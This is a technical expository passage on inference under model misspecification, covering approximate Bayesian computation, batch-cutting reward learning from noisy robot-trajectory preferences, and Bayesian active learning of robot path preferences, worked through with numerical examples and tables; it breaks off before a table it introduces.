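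With this approach, the researcher doesn't have to claim that the loss describes real errors. For example, the loss could compare whole datasets instead of summaries if that gives more stable results. But the outcome is no longer the posterior of a stated model of behaviour, and the researcher has to choose w.

Schmon and colleagues tested the idea on 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 2, using a simulator that wrongly fixed the variance at 1. Because they knew the true error distribution, they could compare an algorithm that used it exactly with ABC tuned to give nearly the same posterior. From 1.5 million simulations, ABC produced the equivalent of more than 11,000 independent draws and the exact algorithm about 2,700. At every degree of misspecification they tried, losses that compared whole datasets also gave more stable estimates of the mean than a loss based on summaries.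 These are gains in efficiency and stability, though not necessarily in accuracy, on a problem with one parameter.

### When no hypothesis can match the data

Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016) proved in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* that, if the simulator is correct, the draws ABC accepts concentrate on the true parameters as data accumulate and the tolerance shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. The proof requires that the summaries converge to fixed limits, that different parameters have different limits, and that the prior gives some weight to values near the truth.

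Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2019), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, asked what happens when the simulator is wrong. Let b₀ be the limit of the observed summaries and b(θ) the limit of the simulated ones. They define

ε* = the smallest distance between b(θ) and b₀ over all θ

and call the model misspecified, for the purposes of ABC, if ε* is greater than zero. A false simulator can pass this test if some θ happens to reproduce the summaries. The simulator of a flawless Alice fails it when she misses one turning in five, because ε* is then two minutes. Adding slips to the simulator at the right rate brings ε* back to zero.

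An error that depends on context is harder to absorb. Suppose a shop offers a target product and a competitor, and 60% of customers buy the target. The shop then adds a decoy, a product plainly worse than the target. Nobody buys the decoy, but the target's share rises to 80%. A model without context effects gives each product a fixed utility, so it predicts the same share s for the target in both menus. The Euclidean distance between prediction and data is

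√((s − 0.6)² + (s − 0.8)²)

which is smallest at s = 0.7, where it equals 0.141.

A program with a tolerance of 0.14 rejects every value of s. With a tolerance of 0.15, it accepts values between about 0.665 and 0.735, none of which matches either menu. If the plain menu reflects what customers want, the program has falsely eliminated s = 0.6. It accepts 0.6 only when the tolerance reaches 0.2, and it then accepts every value from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the plain menu implies that the target's utility is 0.41 higher than its competitor's. At s = 0.7 the difference is 0.85, about twice as much.

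Frazier, Robert and Rousseau proved that accept/reject ABC converges to this compromise. If the tolerance approaches ε* from slightly above as the data accumulate, the accepted draws concentrate on what they call the *pseudo-true value*, the θ that minimises the distance. With more customers, the program's accepted draws would therefore cluster more tightly around 0.7.

The pseudo-true value also depends on how the researcher measures distance. If the squared error in the plain menu counts three times as much, the best s is 0.65. With the sum of absolute differences, every s from 0.6 to 0.8 fits equally well, and the draws converge to that range. If the model is correct, the choice of distance makes no difference in the limit. The choice of summaries also matters. A researcher who recorded only the pooled share, from equal numbers of customers in each menu, would observe 70%, find that s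 = 0.7 fits perfectly, and have no sign that the model was wrong.

Graded weights do not move the answer. Under a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ for each menu, the weight of s is proportional to

exp(−(2(s − 0.7)² + 0.02) ÷ 2σ²)

No value of s can remove the 0.02 from the misfit. It reduces every weight by the same factor, so it cancels when the program divides by the total, and the peak stays at s = 0.7. With σ = 0.1, the hypothesis s = 0.6 keeps 37% of the peak's weight, so the program has not eliminated it, but it will never have the highest weight, however many more customers behave the same way.

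In *Probably approximate Bayesian computation*, Ridgway (2017) reached a similar conclusion for finite samples and an exponential kernel. He bounded the distance between the average summaries under the ABC posterior and those of the real process by a sum of terms. Some represent sampling variation and the influence of the prior, and can shrink as data accumulate, but one is the smallest distance the model can attain. Ridgway describes some versions of ABC as inherently robust to misspecification, meaning that they come about as close to the observed summaries as the model allows, which for the two menus is still a distance of 0.7.

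A tolerance below ε* can still accept some draws, because a random simulator occasionally matches the data by chance. If 100 customers see each menu and the true share is 0.7 in both, the second simulated share exceeds the first by 20 percentage points or more about once in a thousand runs. Frazier and colleagues warn that draws accepted by chance need not gather around the pseudo-true value. They construct a case where the draws gather around a different value, whose simulated data vary more and so match by chance more often.

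Many users of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) would never see an empty set, because they keep a fixed share of their simulations, such as the closest 1%, however badly those fit the data.

### Intervals that miss and adjustments that drift

A 95% *credible set* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior. If the model is correct, researchers can usually expect about 95% of such ranges, over many datasets, to contain the true parameter. The proportion that contain it is the *coverage*. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau proved that when the model is misspecified, a 95% credible set from ABC can have almost any coverage.

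It also disrupts *regression adjustment*, a common way to make ABC more precise. After accepting a set of draws, the program fits a regression that predicts θ from the simulated summaries. It then shifts each θ to the value that the regression would predict if the simulated summary had matched the data exactly. With a correct model this removes some of the error that the tolerance introduces. With a misspecified one, no θ produces an exact match, and the regression extrapolates to a place the simulator cannot reach. The adjusted draws then concentrate on

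θ* − β × (b(θ*) − b₀)

where θ* is the pseudo-true value and β holds the regression's slopes. The result does not generally minimise the distance, and can even be a value that the researcher had ruled out in advance.

This can happen with the two menus. If three times as many customers see the plain menu, and all values of s are equally plausible beforehand, the slopes are about 0.75 for the plain menu and 0.25 for the decoy menu. The adjustment moves the estimate from 0.7 to 0.65, so the two programs disagree by five percentage points even though they use the same data and simulator.

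*Model Misspecification in ABC* uses a running example that Schmon and colleagues later borrowed. The simulator produces 100 normally distributed numbers with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The real data have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, 2 or 3. The summaries are the sample mean and variance, and the program accepts the closest 1% of 25,000 simulations. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each variance and counted how often a 95% credible set contained the true mean.

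| Variance of the real data | Accept/reject | Standard regression adjustment | Modified adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct model) | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 71% |

The standard adjustment produced sets of about the same width in every row, so a user would have seen no loss of precision while the coverage fell by half. The researchers' own modified adjustment shifts the draws towards summaries simulated at the accept/reject estimate, instead of towards the observed summaries. This kept the estimates stable but left the sets too narrow.

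In this example, a wrong variance does not move the best-fitting mean, so the pseudo-true value equals the true one and only the intervals are wrong. In the two-menu case, the pseudo-true value is itself wrong, so even a set with perfect coverage of 0.7 would mislead the shop about its plain menu.

### Detecting the problem

One of the two checks Frazier and colleagues propose is to plot the share of accepted draws against the tolerance. With a correct model and a single parameter, the plot should be close to a straight line towards zero, but if the model is misspecified, the plot bends and reaches zero before the tolerance does, near ε*. For example, suppose all values of s between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. If both menus had a share of 0.7, halving the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.15 would halve the acceptance rate, from 42% to 21%. With the observed shares of 0.6 and 0.8, the rate falls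 from 37% to 7%. The plot can miss small departures from the model. In the running example, the researchers could see a clear bend only once the real variance was above about 1.33.

The other check compares the estimates with and without regression adjustment, which should nearly agree if the model is correct. The researchers ran both methods on 100 datasets from the simulator and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the cut-off for too much disagreement. Comparing the estimated means then detected the misspecification in 96% of datasets with a variance of 2 and 99% of those with a variance of 3.

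This second check can miss the model's error in the two-menu example. If equal numbers of customers see each menu, both slopes are about 0.5. The prediction is 0.1 too high for one menu and 0.1 too low for the other, so the corrections cancel and both methods give 0.7. The check then detects no error, although the model is as wrong as before and the acceptance plot would still bend.

A simulator can fail both checks because it leaves out random slips or because it leaves out a decoy effect, so the researcher needs other evidence to tell which repair to make.

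### Adjusting the summaries a model cannot match

*Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Weerasinghe, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that tries to limit the damage. It divides the summaries into trusted ones, which the model can match, and doubtful ones, which it may not be able to match. The method first runs ordinary ABC on the trusted summaries alone. It then adds an unknown adjustment γ to each doubtful simulated summary, and accepts a draw only if the trusted summaries and the adjusted ones are both within their tolerances.

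The prior for γ favours values near zero, so that the program adjusts a summary only when needed to fit the data. The researchers try a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly thick tails, and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives a 50% chance that γ is exactly zero and otherwise draws it from the Laplace distribution. If the posterior for γ moves away from zero, the model probably cannot match that summary, so the method also helps diagnose where the model fits poorly.

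In one test, the researchers fitted a single-peaked distribution to 50 datasets with two peaks. For a parameter that governs the tails, the 95% credible sets from standard ABC never contained the pseudo-true value, while those from the robust method always did. The robust posteriors were also more than seven times as wide, which suggests that they overstate the uncertainty. In a second test, on time series, standard ABC without regression adjustment already had full coverage. In all 50 datasets, the robust method flagged the summary that the model could not match. It also flagged a summary that the model could match in 6% of datasets with the Laplace prior and 18% with the spike-and-slab prior.

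The third application, to 1,425 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, has no known right answer. The researchers excluded one summary from the trusted group partly because it could have pushed the estimate towards thin tails, which they considered implausible for these data. That may be sound judgement, but their expectations therefore helped shape the result.

In both simulations, the researchers measured success against the pseudo-true value. The tests therefore show that the method can find the best fit of a wrong model and represent its uncertainty more accurately, but not that it recovers the parameter a researcher cares about.

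Whether the method can protect the parameter from human error depends on which summaries the researcher trusts. Suppose the shop trusts the plain menu and doubts the decoy menu. The first step keeps values of s near 0.6, the second finds an adjustment of about +0.2, and the program keeps the preference inferred from the plain menu. If the shop trusts the decoy menu instead, the program settles near s = 0.8 with an adjustment of about −0.2, and fits the data equally well. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest using preliminary simulations to find out which summaries a model can match, but that does not help here because the model can match either menu on its own. So the method protects the parameter only if the researcher already knows which observations the error did not affect.

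### Applying the results to utility functions

These are general statistical results, and none of the tests involved human choices. To apply them to utility functions, a researcher has to check several conditions that choice data often violate.

The summaries must converge as data accumulate. Purchase shares do this if tastes and the mix of menus stay the same, but not if customers are still learning about the products. Different utility functions must also produce different summaries, as Frazier and colleagues required in 2016. Alice's average commute fails this condition because every θ above 10 gives 30 minutes. Under the Boltzmann rule, doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every share unchanged, so the researcher has to fix either β or the scale of the utilities before the draws can concentrate on a single answer.

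Wilkinson's theorem holds for any kind of data, but the error model behind a tolerance may be a poor fit for human choices. A share cannot exceed 1, so an error of up to 0.1 in either direction makes no sense for a predicted share of 0.95. People also make more mistakes when the options are close in utility, so the size of the error depends on the utilities that the program infers. Wilkinson allows for this by letting the researcher use any distribution that links the simulated summary to the observed one, but the researcher then has to specify that distribution.

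Misspecification becomes more likely when there are more summaries than parameters, as Frazier, Robert and Rousseau note. Each new menu adds a share that the same few utilities must reproduce. The model fits when a researcher observes only the plain menu, but not when the decoy menu is added. The extra data reveal the problem, but the shop still needs a reason to regard the decoy's influence as an error, rather than as part of what its customers want, before it can treat 0.6 as the true preference.

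## Eliminating reward models by counting votes in batches of answers

When a program records every answer separately, its designer can allow for error with a mismatch budget, a limit on how many answers a hypothesis may fail to predict, instead of a distance between summaries. Xie and colleagues use such a budget in a method for teaching robots. They call it *hypothesis space batch cutting* because the program collects answers in batches and applies the budget to each batch. The method is guaranteed to keep the true reward as long as no batch contains too many false answers. They designed their experiments to meet that condition, but a person who makes random mistakes would often violate it.

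### From a comparison to a constraint

The program shows a person two trajectories, records of how a robot moved, and the person says which is better. A reward hypothesis θ assigns a reward to every moment of a trajectory ξ, and J_θ(ξ) is the total. The choice rule is that the person prefers the trajectory with the higher total under their own reward, θ_H. An answer that breaks this rule is *false*, whether the cause is a mistake, two trajectories that look alike, or sabotage.

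Let y be 0 if the person prefers the first trajectory, ξ⁰, and 1 if they prefer the second, ξ¹. Then define

f(θ) = (1 − 2y) × (J_θ(ξ⁰) − J_θ(ξ¹))

The factor 1 − 2y is either 1 or −1, so f(θ) is the total for the preferred trajectory minus the total for the other. A hypothesis is consistent with the answer if f(θ) ≥ 0.

Suppose the hypotheses about a walking robot differ only in θ, the metres of progress the person would give up to avoid one stumble. In the first trajectory, the robot walks 5 metres and stumbles three times, for a total of 5 − 3θ. In the second, it walks 4 metres and stumbles once, for a total of 4 − θ. If the person prefers the second, f(θ) is 2θ − 1, so the answer requires θ to be at least 0.5.

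Earlier cutting methods for robots, some by members of the same team, used rewards that were weighted sums of fixed features, so each answer made a flat cut, as in polyhedral conjoint analysis. Xie and colleagues use neural networks as reward functions. This makes the cuts curved and the surviving region too complicated to describe directly, so their program counts votes instead.

### One vote for each answer

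Each hypothesis gets one vote for every answer in a batch of N that it agrees with. Suppose the walking robot's owner has a true θ of 0.7 and gives five answers, which require θ to be at least 0.2, at least 0.4, at least 0.5, at most 0.6 (which is false) and at most 0.9.

| Value of θ | Votes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 4 |
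| Above 0.9 | 3 |

The strict version of the method keeps only hypotheses that receive all N votes. Here it keeps the values from 0.5 to 0.6 and eliminates the true value.

Xie and colleagues prove two lemmas about the strict version. If every answer is true, θ_H agrees with all of them and survives every batch. A single false answer eliminates θ_H permanently. The false answer makes f(θ_H) negative, so θ_H gets at most N − 1 votes and fails the batch. The program keeps only the members of the old set that pass the latest batch, so θ_H cannot return.

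### A budget for each batch

The repair lowers the number of votes that a hypothesis needs. The designer chooses a *conservativeness level* γ, a cautious estimate of the largest share of false answers in any batch. The program then keeps every hypothesis with at least

⌊(1 − γ)N⌋

votes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Suppose that a batch contains at most ⌈γN⌉ false answers. The true reward agrees with all the others, so

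V(θ_H) ≥ N − ⌈γN⌉ = ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋

where V(θ_H) is its number of votes. The two expressions on the right are equal because subtracting a rounded-up number from a whole number gives the same result as rounding the difference down. The true reward therefore passes the batch. If it was in the initial set and every batch meets the condition, it passes them all.

With five answers and γ = 0.2, a hypothesis about the walking robot needs four votes. The program keeps values from 0.4 to 0.9, including the true value, 0.7. It also keeps 0.45, which the owner's third answer had correctly ruled out, because it can't identify the false answer and so allows a mismatch with any one of the five.

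This proof uses only counting. It doesn't assume that errors are random or independent, so it covers systematic errors and sabotage as well as accidental mistakes, provided each batch contains few enough errors.

The limit on mismatches applies to each batch separately. If N = 10 and γ = 0.2, a hypothesis with two mismatches in each of ten batches survives, despite having twenty mismatches in total. A hypothesis with three mismatches in one batch is eliminated, even if it predicts the other 97 answers correctly.

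### Questions that split the survivors

To find pairs on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, the program holds a sample of M hypotheses. If n of them prefer the first trajectory, the disagreement score is

4n(M − n) ÷ M²

The score is 0 when all M votes agree and 1 when they split evenly. In most of the experiments, M was 16 and the score had to exceed 0.75 before the program would ask the person a question. A split of 4 to 12 scores exactly 0.75, so the minority needed at least five votes.

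For error-free answers, Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of questions. Let the error of a hypothesis be the probability that it ranks a random pair differently from the person. To bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the program needs a number of answers at most proportional to

ζ × (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε) ÷ δ)) × log(1/ε)

Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of hypotheses is. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how quickly the share of disputed pairs grows as the set expands to include hypotheses further from the truth.

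The proof shows that a large enough batch halves the highest possible error among the remaining reward models, so the number of batches grows only with log(1/ε). Reducing the error ε from 10% to 1% roughly doubles that number. The corresponding bound for pairs chosen without regard to disagreement grows with 1/ε, so the same reduction requires at least ten times as many answers.

The bound is a poor guide to the experiments. It needs batches whose size grows with d. The reward networks had more than 130,000 adjustable weights, which probably puts d in the hundreds of thousands at least, while most batches held ten answers. The bound also no longer applies once any answer is false. For positive γ, the researchers say only that they expect a larger budget to require more questions, which is reasonable because each batch removes less.

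### Sixteen networks in place of a region

The 16 hypotheses are neural networks with three hidden layers of 256 units each. After every batch, the program has to adjust their weights so that they pass all the batches so far. Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights improves the result most. A vote count has no useful gradient because a small change in the weights either leaves it the same or makes it jump by a whole vote.

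Xie and colleagues replace each jump with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, so that a network gets part of a vote for an answer it almost agrees with. A second sigmoid turns the total for a batch into a score, which is near 1 if the total is well above the threshold and near 0 if it is well below. The program multiplies the scores of all the batches and, starting from the previous 16 networks, searches for weights that maximize the product.

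This search can end at networks that fail the real test, so the program checks each one against the original vote counts and discards the failures. It then copies some of the survivors, with a little added noise, to bring the number back to 16. These copies may fail the test. The published algorithm does not specify what happens if no network passes, which is how an empty set would show up.

A planner controls the robot by simulating many possible movements and looking for those with the highest average reward across the 16 networks. The guarantee ensures that θ_H stays in the surviving region, but it does not cover this procedure. The 16 networks are a very sparse sample of a space with more than 130,000 dimensions, and they may all be far from θ_H.

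### Results on six simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three are standard control problems: a cart swings up a pole and balances it, a two-legged walker walks forward, and a humanoid stands up from the floor. In two others, a robot hand turns an object, either a cube or a model of a bunny, to a target orientation. In the last, a four-legged Go2 robot stands on its hind legs.

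A program ranked each pair in place of the person, using a known reward function. The researchers then randomly selected a fixed share of the labels in every batch, flipped them, and set γ to that share.

The baseline followed PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning rewards from preferences. It used three networks instead of 16 and fitted them to all the answers under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which a 10% error rate reduced performance by up to 20%.

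The table shows each method's scores under the true reward, averaged over five runs. The first column of scores is for a planner that had access to the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Baseline, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walker-Walk | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
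| Humanoid-Standup | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With 30% false answers, the baseline lost 38% of its error-free score on Walker-Walk, while batch cutting lost 9%. On Cartpole, the baseline lost 70% and batch cutting lost 19%. These gaps are large compared with the variation between runs. On Walker-Walk, for example, the standard deviations were 62 for the baseline and 12 for batch cutting.

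The other three tasks had false rates of 0% and 20%. Their scores are negative, so values nearer zero are better. At 20%, batch cutting scored −0.24 on both hand tasks, while the baseline scored −0.36 with the cube and −0.40 with the bunny. On the Go2 robot task, batch cutting scored −76 and the baseline scored −101, each with a standard deviation of about 20. In the hand tasks, the researchers also gave the program a fixed reward for keeping the fingertips near the object, so it did not have to learn the whole reward from answers.

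Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because there were only five runs. Batch cutting scored better on the humanoid task with 10% false answers (148.0) than with none (134.7), and errors are unlikely to have helped. Walker-Walk also used more data when 20% of the answers were false (120 batches, or 1,200 answers) than when all were true (80 batches, or 800 answers), so some of the method's apparent resistance to error may come from the extra answers.

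The type of error also favoured batch cutting. The researchers flipped labels regardless of how far apart the two trajectories were in reward, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model most errors fall on close pairs. With the baseline's β of 10 for Cartpole, a person has about one chance in 22,000 of preferring a trajectory that is one point worse, so fitting each clear-cut false answer distorts the baseline's rewards. The experiment therefore compared a method given the exact rate of false answers with one that assumed the wrong pattern of errors. A Bradley–Terry model with an added constant error rate would have been a stronger baseline.

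The researchers then tried γ values of 0, 10%, 20% and 30% on Walker-Walk while holding the false rate at 20%. Performance dropped sharply at γ = 0, but raising γ to 30%, above the actual false rate, made little difference. In separate tests on the same task, asking only about pairs with enough disagreement sped up learning, and batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 answers gave similar results.

### When slips are independent

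Flipping a fixed share of labels gives each batch of ten exactly two false answers at a 20% rate, so γ = 0.2 always suffices. Real slips don't arrive in equal portions. If each answer is independently false with probability e, the number of false answers in a batch follows a binomial distribution, and the true reward passes with probability

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 0 to ⌈γN⌉, of C(N, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(N − k)

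where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N.

When e = 0.2, the probability that a batch of ten has more than two false answers is 0.32. If γ = 0.2, the true reward therefore survives one batch with probability 0.68 and ten batches with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.02. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of γ. Its last column is for a useless hypothesis that agrees with each answer half the time.

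| γ | Votes needed | Truth survives one batch | Truth survives ten batches | Useless hypothesis survives one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.0000000002 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

A designer who sets γ to the average error rate will therefore almost certainly eliminate the true reward within ten batches. Over the 120 batches of the Walker-Walk experiment, the probability of keeping the true reward at γ = 0.3 would be about two in ten million.

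Raising γ to 0.6 would increase this probability to 0.90, and 120 batches would still almost certainly eliminate the useless hypothesis. But a hypothesis that ranks one pair in ten wrongly would survive with probability 0.58. So the designer can protect the true reward over a long session only by also keeping many hypotheses that are nearly right.

Larger batches are a better remedy because the share of false answers varies less in them. Suppose the person gives 100 answers, e is 0.2 and γ is 0.3.

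| Batches | Truth survives all 100 answers |
|---|---|
| 10 batches of 10 | 0.28 |
| 5 batches of 20 | 0.64 |
| 2 batches of 50 | 0.94 |
| 1 batch of 100 | 0.99 |

This works only if γ is higher than the error rate. At γ = 0.2, even a single batch of 100 has only a 0.56 probability of keeping the true reward, and if γ is below the error rate, larger batches make false elimination more likely. Larger batches also make the program wait longer before it can eliminate anything and choose better questions. Xie and colleagues found that batch size made little difference, but they flipped a fixed share of labels, which makes every batch size satisfy the guarantee equally well, so their test could not have shown how batch size affects false elimination.

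The error rate may also rise during a session, since the questions move towards close choices, as they did for the renter. A budget that was large enough at the start could then be too small by the end. At γ = 0.3, the true reward passes a batch of ten with probability 0.99 if the error rate is 10%, but only 0.65 if it is 30%.

### High scores after a false elimination

The robot might still perform well if slips were independent. The experiments scored how well it moved, and a program that has eliminated θ_H can still keep rewards that lead to nearly the same movements as θ_H would.

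Any surviving reward model must rank at least one pair differently from θ_H. Changing the scale of θ_H, for example by doubling every reward, leaves all the rankings unchanged, so the rescaled copy gets the same votes and fails the same batch. The difference in rankings may matter little, though. Two owners with θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.7 disagree only about pairs where the trade-off is between 0.6 and 0.7 metres per stumble avoided, and they would probably choose the same walk from most collections.

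A network with more than 130,000 weights can also fit a false answer about one pair while ranking most other pairs correctly. The number of false answers it must fit depends on γ. When a batch of ten contains four false answers and the budget is three, θ_H fails by one vote, and a rival that otherwise agrees with it can pass by matching one of the four. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false and γ = 0.3, false answers beyond the budget average 0.16 per batch. Over 120 batches, or 1,200 answers, such a rival would have to match about 19 false answers. At γ = 0 it would have to match all the false answers, or about 240.

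This may explain the γ test results on Walker-Walk. At γ = 0, the first batch eliminated θ_H and every later batch forced the networks to fit two more false answers, so their rewards steadily worsened. With independent slips and γ = 0.3, the program would also eliminate θ_H, perhaps within the first ten batches, but the surviving rewards might stay close to it. Averaging 16 networks would help further if they made different exceptions.

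Some data from real people also suggest that good performance is weak evidence that the answers were right. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared labels from a simulated person with labels from a crowd of people on three control tasks in which a robot stands, walks or runs. The resulting policies could perform similarly even without strong agreement between the two sets of labels.

A false elimination may be harmless if the engineer only wants the robot to walk. It matters more if the engineer treats the learned reward as a description of what the person wants, or reuses it on a different robot or terrain, where the pairs that the networks rank wrongly could become important.

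### Systematic errors and tests with people

The guarantee makes no assumption about the cause of errors, but the way the program chooses questions makes systematic errors hard to keep within the budget. Suppose the owner watches the walking robot on a small screen, where stumbles look less serious. Their true θ is 0.7, but they answer as someone with θ = 0.5 would. At first, few answers are false, because most pairs have the same winner at either value. These errors fit within the budget, so both hypotheses survive.

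Once the surviving values lie mainly between 0.5 and 0.7, the program asks mostly about pairs on which they disagree. The owner answers all of these questions wrong, so a batch of ten gives the true reward no votes, and the program eliminates it at any γ up to 0.9. A higher γ would require no votes and so eliminate nothing. If the owner instead made random mistakes 20% of the time, the same ten questions would still give the true reward about eight votes.

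A program supplied all the answers in the six experiments, so they cannot show how often either kind of error would occur with human answers. Metcalf and colleagues found that simulated labels were a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances. The number of questions could also be a problem in a human trial, since people may make more mistakes as they tire. At a 20% false rate, the hand tasks used 400 answers and the humanoid task 1,500.

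Other researchers try to remove false answers before they can affect the reward. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues filter the data during training with a discriminator, a component that separates trustworthy labels from suspect ones. As with hard elimination, a wrong decision about one label can affect later decisions, and they try to limit the accumulated error by giving the reward model a better starting point. Xie and colleagues point out that batch cutting never has to identify the false answers. The experiments described above compare it only with the PEBBLE-style baseline. On their project page, Xie and colleagues name two more baselines, PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning, but give no scores for either, so it remains unclear whether batch cutting works better than filtering.

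Researchers could also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested with human participants whether researchers can bring expressed preferences closer to the model that a learning algorithm assumes. For batch cutting, that would mean getting people to judge a trajectory by its total reward. Someone who judges it by, say, how it ends can give answers that count as false without making any slips, and the designer would need to include those answers in γ too.

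## Replacing cuts with an assumed error rate in robot path preferences

A vote threshold keeps or discards a hypothesis based on its mismatches with people's choices. If the designer assumes a rate at which people answer wrongly, each mismatch can instead lower the hypothesis's probability. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, made this change to their earlier method for robots that share a factory floor with people. That method assumed that users never contradict the model, so every answer cut away part of the space of possible weights.

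The factory's operator first marks rules on a map, such as areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits. The operator may let a robot break a minor rule if that saves enough time, but would find it hard to say how much time each rule is worth. The program therefore shows two paths and asks which is better. It assumes that the cost of a path is

C = t + φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

where t is the travel time, φ₁ measures how much the path breaks the first rule, and w₁ is the time the operator would give up to avoid one unit of that violation. A reward hypothesis is a complete set of weights, and the best path is the one with the lowest cost. If the operator always prefers the cheaper path, each answer makes a flat cut through the space of weights, as in polyhedral conjoint analysis.

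### An accuracy instead of a cut

In the newer model, the operator prefers the cheaper path only with probability p, which Wilde and colleagues call the user's accuracy. They require p to be above ½, so that the model predicts answers better than a coin toss. If p is the same for every question and errors are independent, a hypothesis with m mismatches in n answers has the likelihood

p^(n − m) × (1 − p)^m

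Each mismatch lowers a hypothesis's likelihood by a factor of p ÷ (1 − p) relative to a rival that predicted the answer. With p = 0.9, the factor is nine. With p = 1, one mismatch makes the likelihood zero, and the method becomes hard elimination again. For any smaller p, 1 − p is a floor on the likelihood of each answer.

In the flat example, the person with w = 0.6 made a mistake on the fourth of six questions. The table shows the result of applying a 10% error rate to those answers, starting from equal probabilities for all nine weights.

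| Answers so far | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, with the slip at t = 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One more, correct, at t = 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Two more, both correct, at t = 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The likelihood floor does not prevent the early mistake. After six answers the program assigns 80% probability to the wrong weight, and it would recommend mostly the same flats as a program that used hard elimination. But it can now recover, and because 0.5 and 0.6 are both still possible, it is worth asking again at 0.55.

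### Weights that lead to the same path

Many weights can make the same path best. Suppose a robot can cross two walkways and arrive in 60 seconds, cross one and arrive in 70, or cross none and arrive in 100. If w is the number of seconds the operator would give up to avoid one crossing, the first path is best when w is below 10, the second when it is between 10 and 30, and the third when it is above 30. Wilde and colleagues call a set of weights that share the same best path an *equivalence region*. The program only needs to learn which region contains the operator's weights, so it can track one probability for each path instead of a distribution over every possible w.

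This requires a third case in the likelihood. An operator who compares the first path with the third will prefer the third if w is above 20, a value that falls inside the middle region. If the operator chooses the third path, the program multiplies the probability of each region by

- p if all its weights predict that choice (here, w above 30)
- 1 − p if all its weights predict the opposite choice (w below 10)
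- ½ if its weights disagree (w between 10 and 30).

The ½ is a convention, and it can make a wrong region more probable than the correct one. An operator with w = 25 would correctly choose the third path. With equal priors and p = 0.9, this answer leaves the probability of the correct middle region at 0.33 and raises that of the region above 30 to 0.60. A correct comparison of the second and third paths then raises the middle region to 0.71. Wilde and colleagues note that learning slows when most comparisons cut through the true region.

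The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of rules, so in practice the program uses only a sample of the regions. A region outside the sample starts with probability zero and stays at zero whatever the error rate.

### Results with simulated operators

The 2019 tests used three sets of rules that people had drawn on the layout of a real industrial facility. The sets had 26, 41 and 52 constraints, and the answers all came from simulated operators. In the first experiment, these operators followed the Boltzmann rule and answered correctly about 90% of the time. After 30 questions, the learning program had converged on the true region in 70% of 180 trials, compared with 40% for volume removal, another way to choose questions.

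Convergence depended heavily on how accurately the simulated operators answered. When they gave wrong answers at a constant rate of 20%, only 42% of trials converged with the new method and 20% with volume removal. On a different map, of a university campus with 50 randomly generated constraints, the true region reached a probability of at least 0.9 within 50 questions in half the trials.

Wilde and colleagues developed the method further in two papers, again with simulated users. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) judged the program by how much worse its learned path was for the user than the best path, instead of by the error in its weights. In a driving task, this path error in one traffic situation predicted the path error in others well (a correlation of 0.92), while the error in the weights did not (0.28). So a program that settles on slightly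 wrong weights may still drive as the user wants. But for a robot moving between places on a map, neither measure predicted performance on new journeys.

*Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring* (Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith, 2021) uses cuts again but allows for wrong answers. Its program plans tours for a team of robots that collect environmental data. Before each question, the program makes ten copies of the answers so far, reverses each answer in each copy with probability 0.2, and applies the resulting cuts. With the renter's six answers, a copy would keep all six unchanged with probability 0.8⁶, giving w = 0.5, and would reverse only the fourth with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁵, giving w = 0.6. The first outcome is four times as likely as the second, the same ratio as under a constant error rate of 20%. After 20 questions in a test with 17 protected areas, the learned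 tours collected 95% of the reward of near-optimal ones, compared with 82% for a version that chose its questions by information gain.

### Constant errors and Boltzmann errors

A constant error rate assumes that a person is as likely to slip when choosing between two similar flats as between a good flat and a terrible one. The Boltzmann rule, also called softmax, assumes that slips are more common when the options are close in value. The next table shows the probability of the true weight, w = 0.6, after six answers, one of which is a slip. As before, a and b add up to 20 in every pair.

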